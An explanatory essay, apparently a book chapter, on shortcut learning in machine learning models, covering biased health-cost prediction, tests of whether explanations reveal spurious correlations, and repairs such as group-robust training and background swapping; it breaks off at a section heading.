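Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. It was typical of algorithms that affected millions of people. The algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised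 the share of patients getting extra help who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

More varied data would not repair this fault. If the loss is the squared error, the best possible model predicts the average cost for patients with a given record *x*:

$$h^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid X = x]$$

The health system wants the average need for care instead. Suppose two patients have the same illness, which would cost 10,000 dollars a year to treat fully, but one has trouble getting appointments and receives only 6,000 dollars' worth of care. A perfect cost prediction is 10,000 for one and 6,000 for the other. If the programme accepts everyone above 8,000, it turns away the patient who is already getting too little treatment. More patients and more detailed records would only bring the predictions closer to these costs.

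New pictures can reveal the fault in the snow rule, because a husky on snow is labelled "husky" and the rule calls it a wolf. No new patient can reveal the fault in the cost rule while cost remains the label, just as no new picture could if every snowy picture were labelled "wolf". A test at another hospital would not reveal it either if that test also compared predictions with costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with a separate measure, signs of uncontrolled illness in the patients.

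According to HealthExec, a trade publication, the researchers changed the label, retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, and this reduced the bias by 84 per cent. Some of the remaining bias may be harder to remove, because people who rarely see a doctor probably have fewer of their illnesses on record.

### Shortcuts in newer models

Most of these cases are from 2020 or earlier, and developers now usually start from models pretrained on far more data. Sarridis and colleagues' tests of image-and-text models suggest that more data helps somewhat but a larger model alone does not.

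*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) separates the shortcuts available in a text dataset from those a model uses. Its main task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, for example, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), but a model may not have learned to rely on it.

They had a large language model propose surface patterns of this kind, each written as a short computer test, and kept the patterns linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrote sentences to remove a pattern without changing how the two sentences were related. If the classifier became less confident in the linked label, it had been relying on the pattern.

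BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not use the patterns linked to contradiction. It has almost the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer and on more text. The extra pretraining may have removed about a third of these shortcuts, but two models are too few to show that it was the reason. When the task was classifying reviews as positive or negative, Ravuru and Srivastava found no pattern that the models exploited. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards, so we can't infer much from these counts about the language models people use today.

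In a more recent study of sound, *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used a large public collection of recordings. They chose pairs of sounds that naturally occur together, such as applause and laughter. For each of five pairs, they trained one classifier on clips where the target sound always came with its companion, and another on clips where it never did. All the classifiers were built on the same pretrained audio network. The table shows their scores on new clips.

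| Target sound and companion | Trained with companion, tested with it | Trained with companion, tested without it | Trained without companion, tested with it | Trained without companion, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
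| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

Each score is the average of how often the classifier recognised the target sound and how often it correctly rejected other sounds. The clips of other sounds were the same in both tests, so only the target clips could lower the score, and the recognition rate fell by twice as much as the score did. For liquid, the recognition rate of the classifier trained with speech fell by about 54 percentage points once the speech was gone.

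The classifiers trained without companions help check whether the clips without companions were simply harder. For liquid, this classifier scored the same on clips with and without companions, so the whole drop in score for the classifier trained with them probably comes from relying on speech. For birds, it did better on the windy clips, so nearly half of the other classifier's drop may not come from a shortcut.

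Bolaños and colleagues found no sign of a shortcut for dogs and clocks, where the small difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.433). A bark is usually much louder than a ticking clock, which would make it the more available sound, but the study did not test this. The test also had only about 50 clips of each sound, too few to detect a slight reliance on the clock. The researchers selected clips in which the sounds always occurred together, so finding shortcuts in four of five cases does not show how common they are in ordinary collections.

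Larger audio models can also have this problem. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) studied classifiers that learn a new sound from one or five examples. They mixed sounds such as coughs with unrelated backgrounds such as a vacuum cleaner, keeping the background 8 decibels quieter. Many methods that did well when the background stayed the same did much worse when it changed, including some that used large pretrained audio models. As with the snow detector's 20 photographs, a few examples can easily all share the same background.

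## Can explanations show that a model has solved the wrong task?

Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that an explanation can make a gap in an optimisation problem visible, and some of the cases above support this. LIME revealed the model's use of header words in the newsgroup messages, and heatmaps revealed the use of the tag on the horse pictures, although nobody had suspected either. But these successes can't show how often explanations miss a shortcut, because researchers can't report shortcuts they didn't notice. To find out, researchers have to build faulty models on purpose and check whether the explanations reveal the faults.

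*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether post hoc explanations, which are produced after a model is trained, can show that the model has solved the wrong task.

### Models with a known fault

Adebayo and colleagues used three sets of images: hand X-rays for estimating a child's stage of bone development, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a background blur to the training images of one class. In one version, the hand X-rays from the pre-puberty group carried the tag "MGH".

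They then measured how much each model relied on the signal. Take the pictures without the signal that a model *h* assigns to other classes, and add the signal to each. The spurious score is the share that switch to class *j*, the class that had the signal in training:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(h(X_{\text{signal}}) = j \mid h(X) \neq j\bigr)$$

If adding the tag moves 180 of 200 such X-rays to the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

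They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution scores each pixel by its influence on a prediction and displays the scores as a heatmap.
- Concept activation measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user has chosen, such as a hospital tag.
- Training point ranking lists the training examples that most affected a prediction.

For concept activation, the user first collects pictures that contain the concept. A simple classifier learns to separate them from other pictures using the network's activations, the numbers inside one of its layers. The classifier's weights give a direction *v* that represents the concept. The sensitivity of the score for class *j* is then

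$$\nabla f_j(a) \cdot v$$

where *a* stands for the activations that a picture produces and *f*<sub>*j*</sub> for the class score as a function of them. A positive value means that a small step towards the concept raises the score.

### How well the explanations worked

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity. They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows their results on hand X-rays for heatmaps made with the plain gradient and with guided backpropagation.

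| Comparison | Tag, gradient | Tag, guided | Blur, gradient | Blur, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: spurious model's heatmap and an ideal one that marks only the signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern: spurious and normal models' heatmaps, signal absent | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm: spurious and normal models' heatmaps, signal present | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

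A high number is good in the first row and bad in the other two. The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well but hardly marked the blur, so even a user who knew about the blur would have struggled to confirm that the model relied on it.

False alarms are just as serious. The heatmaps of normal models also tended to highlight the tag in pictures that had one, although those models ignored it. On the dog photographs, these heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 with the ideal heatmap for a spurious model. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it.

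The second row represents a user who doesn't know about the signal and has only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps fail to warn this user. The evidence is less clear than they suggest, because three of the four heatmap methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag on hand X-rays, which is weak similarity by their own guide. The heatmaps of spurious and normal models did look different, but a user with only one model can't make that comparison. It would also help to know how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ.

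Concept activation revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for each directly. When they tested only genuine medical concepts, such as the bones a radiologist checks, they found no statistically significant difference between spurious and normal models. They also considered a method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples they tried and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

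When a spurious model classified a tagged X-ray, training point ranking placed more tagged training examples at the top, but also more examples from the correct class. A user who didn't know about the tag could take the correct-class examples as a sign that the model was working well.

### What 200 people decided

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

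| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who did not know what to look for did not conclusively reject the spurious models with any method. Among those who did know, only the users of concept activation rejected them. That method had an advantage because its results refer to concepts by name, while users have to work out what a bright area in a heatmap means.

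Each kind of explanation lowered the uninformed group's median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3. The drop means little for training point ranking, because the normal model also got a 3. With heatmaps and concept activation the normal model kept its 4, so these users correctly favoured it but were not sure enough to reject the spurious one. A warning without an explanation did not help people find the fault.

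Adebayo and colleagues describe the 200 participants as practitioners, but only 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field, so experts might have done better.

Explanations can also make people trust a bad model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an online experiment which found, as its title indicates, that "trust junk" in an explanation could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful.

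### Why the snow was easier to find

The wolf and husky experiment was an easier test, which may explain why its results seem to contradict these. Nearly all the students named snow after seeing LIME's explanations, but snow is easy to see, the test pictures included a husky on snow, and 12 of the 27 students had already suspected the background.

Adebayo and colleagues advise that a heatmap can confirm a shortcut only if the picture contains the signal and the user explains the class that the signal indicates. Explaining why a husky on snow was classified as "wolf" meets both conditions. Van Busschbach's explanations of "husky" predictions met neither condition, and every patch got a weight of zero.

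However, a user doesn't always need to know the shortcut in advance. Nobody suspected the newsgroup headers or the horse tag, but both appeared in the examples the researchers examined and looked out of place. Builders who still have their own held-out X-rays would see the "MGH" tags in the pre-puberty group and would probably see the heatmaps highlight them. Adebayo and colleagues open their paper with a harder case, in which an engineer receives somebody else's finished model. If none of the engineer's own X-rays has the tag, no heatmap can highlight it.

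Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a better-controlled study on a similar set of wolf and husky pictures. Participants had to predict a biased classifier's answers instead of saying whether they trusted it. They first studied pictures with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, and then predicted its answers to new pictures without heatmaps. Each group of 30 saw only one kind of heatmap or none, so nobody improved simply by seeing the same pictures twice.

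By the third and last session, people who had never seen heatmaps predicted 62.9 per cent of the answers correctly. Those who had seen them predicted between 67.9 and 84.1 per cent, depending on the method. The best method was Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions.

Heatmaps also helped a little when the task was to classify leaves, which is hard for non-experts. But they gave no consistent help with a set of ImageNet photographs, half of which a good classifier had got wrong. In the last session, people without heatmaps correctly predicted 58.8 per cent of the classifier's answers, while people with heatmaps predicted between 54.1 and 62.6 per cent, depending on the method. Grad-CAM, which had helped most with the wolves, gave the worst results on these photographs.

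*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiments, adds that the classifier had misclassified half of the wolf and husky examples shown to participants. So participants, like the students in 2016, saw pictures that broke the pattern.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain more information about shortcuts than people can use. They replaced the human reader with a classifier trained to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal model.

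For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on those from the other 30 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on the test models, so guessing gives 0.5.

The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier were as good as possible, its average loss in bits would be

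$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{JS}(P_{\text{spurious}}, P_{\text{normal}})$$

where *D*<sub>*JS*</sub>, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. In practice the classifiers were seldom good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

| Explanation | Two-dimensional shapes: square / stripe / noise | Three-dimensional shapes: square / stripe / noise |
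|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.80 / 0.83 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Influential training examples | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.87 / 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.72 / 0.57 |

With three-dimensional shapes, the classifier could identify a spurious model almost perfectly from heatmaps of pictures that had no signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use to do the same.

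They also found a weakness in the earlier similarity measures. On simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known signal, close to the 1.000 for a perfect explanation. Their own score separated the two clearly, with 0.51 for the noise and 0.82 for the perfect explanation.

But the finding about people still stands despite the reply. Cardozo and colleagues call the signals unknown, yet they trained each classifier on explanations from 140 models that they had already labelled as spurious or normal for one signal. Someone who suspects a single model has no such collection, and would have to decide which fault to plant before building one. The classifier may also rely on a shortcut, since it could use any consistent difference between the two sets of models to tell them apart. The study shows that the explanations contain the information, at least for simple shapes,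 but people still need a way to extract it.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects post hoc explanation for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. Such an explanation is a second, simpler model that approximates the original. Rudin argues that if it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

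Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction may cite features the model does not use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Similarly, on wolf photographs from the original training source, a rule about the animal's face would reproduce every answer of a snow detector, so the rule could be mistaken for an explanation of the detector.

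Heatmaps also show where the important pixels are but not how the model uses them. Rudin shows heatmaps of the same dog photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Heatmaps often highlight edges whatever the label. A researcher who displays only the heatmap for the correct label can therefore make a poor model look sensible.

Rudin recommends models whose own calculations people can follow. One such design for images is the prototype network. During training, it selects parts of training pictures as typical examples of each class, such as the head of a particular sparrow. To classify a new picture, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities, so the prototypes are part of the calculation itself. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary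 networks they are based on.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. If many different models come close to the best possible accuracy (the same Rashomon set that makes test scores uninformative), at least one is probably simple enough to understand. In one Florida county, for example, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

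An interpretable model can still solve the wrong task. A prototype network trained on the 20 wolf and husky photographs might well learn a patch of snow as a prototype for wolves. But a user could find that patch by looking through the prototypes, without needing a picture of a husky on snow. A background blur would be harder to spot this way, because a blurred patch of grass may look like any other patch of grass.

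Some models that explain themselves even create new shortcuts. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) studies systems in which one part selects a piece of the input, such as a few words, and another part makes the prediction from that piece alone. Training the two parts together can produce a misleading correlation that was not in the data. For example, if the first part happened to select "the" from positive reviews and "and" from negative ones, the second part could classify every review correctly. The displayed words would be the true basis of the prediction but would have nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion.

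### Reading a network's internal features

More recently, researchers have looked for shortcuts inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations in one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats these interpretations as hypotheses to be tested in controlled experiments.

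Such tests give mixed results. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), blurring the parts of an image linked to selected features weakened an aircraft classifier's prediction more than blurring random parts did. But individual features did not always have a clear meaning or decide the prediction on their own.

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to find shortcuts automatically. They use a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which shows how features in earlier layers influence features in later ones. When they switched off the ten features most strongly linked to a class in the image network CLIP, average accuracy on 50 classes fell from 60 to 22 per cent. Switching off random features did not lower it.

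Chen and colleagues treat a feature as a shortcut if it strongly influences a class but rarely appears in pictures of that class. Their method picked out graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars and bird feeders as a shortcut for hummingbirds, which matches earlier findings by other researchers.

This rule would fail on the original wolf photographs. Snow appears in every wolf picture there and would strongly influence the label, so Chen and colleagues would classify it as causal. They try to avoid this problem by combining pictures from three large collections, but that works only if the collections contain enough wolves without snow. They also acknowledge that a person still has to interpret the features and that their diagrams don't fully capture cause and effect.

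In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues removed a shortcut from a classifier trained on Waterbirds, the pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, by switching off the features that mattered for only one of the two backgrounds and keeping those that mattered for both. Accuracy on waterbirds shown on land rose from 48 to 71 per cent, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98 to 95 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active features instead lowered accuracy on the same waterbirds to 22 per cent, so the choice of features mattered. To choose them, Chen and colleagues first had to sort the training pictures by background. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar procedure, which starts by dividing the pictures according to whether they contain the shortcut. Both methods therefore help only once someone suspects that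 the model relies on the background.

### From a suspicion to a test

Looking inside a model doesn't remove the ambiguity in its training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* illustrates this with an imaginary translation system whose training texts mention only male doctors and no other men. One neuron makes the system choose the Spanish masculine article "el". The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would make the system biased, or men, which would be harmless. The training texts fit both interpretations. A neuron that responds to every wolf on snow and to no husky on grass is ambiguous in the same way, and only a picture that shows a wolf without snow, or snow without a wolf, can reveal which one it detects.

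The same paper therefore sets three standards for interpretations. They should be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove them wrong; reproducible, meaning that they hold up when someone repeats the analysis or changes the data; and predictive, meaning that they let us predict what the model will do in new conditions. None of the four families of methods it rates, including sparse autoencoders, clearly meets all three. For example, the claim that a classifier "looks at the background" is too vague to test, but a handful of edited photographs could refute the claim that it will call a husky a wolf if we paste snow behind the dog.

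Language models can also explain their own decisions in words, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges these explanations by how well they help predict the model's behaviour. It finds that they help, but also describes how they can fail, by naming a feature that had no influence or leaving out one that did. An omission is more dangerous when the model relies on a shortcut, because the reader gets plausible reasons and has no cause to look further.

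Ravuru and Srivastava's check on text classifiers shows how to test whether a model relies on a suspect pattern. One of their patterns pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It was strongly associated with contradiction in the training data (odds ratio 10.01), but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. Someone who had looked only at the data would have wrongly concluded that both models did.

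Using a language model to propose the patterns also reduces the need for a person to guess the shortcut. On a collection of online comments, a search for the single words most closely tied to abuse found only insults. The language model's patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that the collection tracks, although nobody had given the model the group labels. Its training data may already have described this bias, however, since researchers have written about it often. The method finds only patterns that someone can write as a short computer test, so it would miss a shortcut such as a writer's general style. Because an edit can change more than the intended pattern, the measured effect may overstate how much the classifier relies on that pattern.

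Someone who already suspects a particular shortcut may not need an explanation, because they can test for it directly. The spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used to sort their models is one such test, and it requires only some pictures and a way of adding the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a similar test when they pasted the horse tag onto a Ferrari. Explanations are therefore mainly useful for suggesting what to test. They can do this well if the shortcut appears in the examples people look at, if people can see it, and if they know enough about the subject to notice that it doesn't belong.

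Even when an explanation is correct, the reader has to judge whether the model is relying on the right things. Adebayo and colleagues accept that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires expertise in the subject. A heatmap may show that a skin cancer classifier relies on violet marks, but the reader has to know that a doctor drew them. The fault is harder to find in the algorithm that predicted health care costs. An accurate list of its most important features could consist entirely of illnesses and past treatments, which one would expect a measure of medical need to use. To find the fault, the reader would have to ask what the algorithm was predicting, and know that some patients receive less care than others who are equally ill.

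## Can better data or training methods supply what is missing?

Builders who suspect that a model performs a proxy task can try to repair the model, but each repair requires somebody to supply information that the original optimisation problem lacked.

| What the repair adds | Who has to supply it | Must they know the shortcut first? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples, such as huskies on snow | Whoever collects or generates pictures | Usually, or they won't know what to look for |
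| Group labels, which record the background as well as the animal | People who annotate pictures | Yes |
| Several environments, such as different parks | Whoever records where pictures came from | No, but the shortcut's reliability has to vary between environments |
| Unlabelled pictures from the place of use, and labels for a few | The organisation that will use the model | No |
| Expert constraints, such as "ignore the background" | Someone who knows the subject | Yes, at least roughly |

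Adding counterexamples, such as pictures of huskies on snow, is the most direct repair, but a handful may not be enough. Suppose again that the best animal rule is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and that the snow rule is right about all 1,000 training pictures. The builders would have to add 53 counterexamples before the animal rule scored better.

### The Waterbirds test

Researchers often compare repairs on Waterbirds, the pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created it, citing the wolf and husky paper as evidence that models can rely on backgrounds. Its 4,795 training pictures fall into four groups:

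| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that looks only at the background correctly classifies 95 per cent of these pictures but misclassifies every picture in the two rare groups. The usual measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 per cent.

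### Training for the worst group

If every training picture has a group label, builders can change what training minimises. Group-robust training, which Sagawa and colleagues call group DRO, looks for the model whose worst group does best:

$$\min_{h}\;\max_{g}\;L_g(h)$$

Here *L<sub>g</sub>*(*h*) is the average loss of model *h* on the training pictures in group *g*. The background rule and a bird rule that misclassifies 5 per cent of each group both have an average loss of 0.05 over all the pictures, so ordinary training does not favour either. Group-robust training selects the bird rule, because its worst group has a loss of 0.05, while the background rule's worst group has a loss of 1.

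This doesn't work if the network is large enough to memorise the training pictures. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so there is almost nothing for training to correct even in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation in two ways, by penalising large weights much more strongly than usual and by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new Waterbirds pictures.

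| Settings | Ordinary training | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Group-robust training helped somewhat on Waterbirds even with the usual settings. With those settings it made no difference on a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's sex. Group-robust and ordinary training both scored 41.1 per cent on the worst group of faces. With early stopping, group-robust training scored 88.3 per cent on that measure and ordinary training 25.0 per cent. Preventing memorisation made ordinary training worse on Waterbirds, because a network that can't fit every picture lowers its average loss most by fitting the common groups at the expense of the rare ones.

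The builders also have to choose the right groups. Sagawa and colleagues formed theirs from the label and a shortcut they already knew about. Grouping the wolf and husky pictures by time of day would not help keep the model from relying on snow.

Builders without group labels might look for the exceptions among pictures that are hard for a model to classify. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this approach on ten datasets in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. Some difficulty scores picked out exceptions better than chance, and choosing the hardest examples sometimes produced a training set with a weaker shortcut. But models trained on such sets did not reliably do better on their worst group.

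### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on ordinary test pictures but 94 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They concluded that the earlier layers extract features of both bird and background, and that the last layer gives the background too much weight. They therefore retrain only the last layer, which amounts to a logistic regression, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Only this set needs group labels. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026)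 later reported that retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9 to 90.7 per cent.

Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers never extracted. The Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures like Shah and colleagues', with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label, they could not recover the vehicle well from the network's features. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data the method can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

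The snow detector was a logistic regression on fixed features, so its builders could apply this repair by retraining it on equal numbers of photos of each animal with and without snow. This would work only if the features, which come from Inception's early layers, can distinguish wolves from huskies, which is doubtful.

### Comparing environments

Invariance-based training favours features that predict the label equally well in several environments. Suppose that snow correctly indicates the animal in 90 per cent of the pictures from one park and 60 per cent from another, while the shape of the muzzle is equally reliable in both. A method such as invariant risk minimisation penalises a model for using a feature whose relationship with the label changes between environments, so nobody has to identify snow as the shortcut. But if the pictures from both parks show wolves only in winter and huskies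 only in summer, snow predicts the label as consistently as the muzzle does, and the method does not penalise its use. Gains from invariance-based training have often been modest. Roder and Schweighofer tested CORAL, a related method that makes the statistics of a network's features similar across environments. It scored 78.4 per cent on the worst Waterbirds group, only 3.5 points above ordinary training, even though they gave it group labels.

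### Repairs with eight exceptions

Waterbirds has 240 exceptions, and many medical datasets would have far fewer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five repairs on nine versions of five image datasets. Eight of the versions had 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures for choosing settings. Each rare group had eight training and two validation pictures.

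Two of the repairs add an expert constraint. Both start from a direction *v* in the network's activations that represents the shortcut, as in concept activation. To find it, someone has to sort pictures by whether they contain the shortcut. P-ClArC removes the part of the activations that lies along this direction. RR-ClArC instead adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = L_S(h) + \lambda\,\bigl(\nabla f(a)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

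The penalty is zero if a small step towards "snow" leaves the class score *f* unchanged, and λ sets how much it counts.

A fifth repair, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), generates counterexamples. An image generator edits a picture until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then labels the result. If adding snow to a picture of a husky makes the classifier predict "wolf", the teacher still labels it "husky" and the edited picture goes into the training set. The teacher doesn't have to know about the shortcut beforehand.

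Delzer and Bender measured accuracy in each of the four groups and took the mean. The table shows the average of their results over the nine versions, using only the runs with correct group labels.

| Repair | Mean group accuracy | Versions on which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 1 |
| Group-robust training | 71.3% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 2 |
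| CFKD | 84.1% | 6 |

Last-layer retraining often changed almost nothing, because the networks had already memorised the 32 pictures used to retrain them. It did much better on ovarian follicle pictures, with 93 examples per group, raising accuracy from 72.5 to 82.7 per cent. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining on pictures the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training pictures so that every method had the same data. The comparison therefore probably understates what last-layer retraining can do.

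It may also overstate the benefits of CFKD, which Bender helped to develop. CFKD's teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other repairs did not have. A human expert could replace that model, but would have to judge several edited versions of every picture. On one version of a breast cancer dataset, CFKD left mean accuracy unchanged at 75.4 per cent and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent, for reasons Delzer and Bender could not determine.

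Group labels were hard to obtain automatically. Grouping heatmaps by similarity had revealed the blue padding around aeroplanes, but it gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, even when a person drew the boundaries between clusters.

Choosing settings was also unreliable, because a rare group could have only two validation pictures. A model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. If builders try 20 settings and each gives a model that guesses independently, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that at least one will get both right. This problem badly affected RR-ClArC, which has many settings to tune. Its results sometimes changed by more than ten points when Delzer and Bender switched from correct group labels to automatic ones, even on a dataset where the two sets of labels were almost identical.

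### Repairs with no exceptions

The original wolf and husky photographs had no exceptions at all. Roder and Schweighofer recreated this situation by removing both rare groups from the Waterbirds training pictures. They also proposed a repair for it, in which a program creates the missing combinations:

1. People divide 287 pictures into a grid and mark which squares contain the bird.
2. A second network learns from these to separate bird from background in all the training pictures.
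3. An image generator fills the hole that each bird leaves in its background.
4. The program pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, and the classifier trains on the results.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. Chang and colleagues' earlier method also alters foregrounds and backgrounds, but needs an exact outline of the object in every training picture.

| Method | With rare groups in training | Without them |
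|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Group-robust training | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 22.0% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92% | 92.2% |

When the training data had no exceptions to the pattern, last-layer retraining, group-robust training and CORAL all did worse than ordinary training. Group-robust training can't give more weight to a group with no pictures, and last-layer retraining needs a balanced set, which nobody can build when two of the four groups are empty.

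Background swapping doesn't need realistic pictures. Filling the hole left by the cut-out bird with the picture's average colour, instead of using an image generator, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Marking too little of the bird did much more harm, presumably because parts of it stayed in the background.

Swapping backgrounds works because somebody has specified that the label depends on the foreground. That person has to know that the shortcut lies in the background, but not that it is snow. The method would not have removed the second pattern in van Busschbach's photographs, the brown wolf parts in about the same spot, because those parts belong to the animal. It would also be hard to apply to a chest X-ray in which most regions can be used to identify the hospital.

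The gains were smaller on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, one of them snow. In its hardest version, each breed appears on two backgrounds in training and on different ones in the test. Background swapping scored 64.3 per cent on the worst group, compared with 51.3 for ordinary training. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, scored 79.9 without any training on the task. Pretraining can therefore supply some of the missing information, perhaps because dogs are common in web pictures. But CLIP scored only 31.5 per cent on the worst Waterbirds group, so builders can't rely on pretraining.

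### Diversify and Disambiguate

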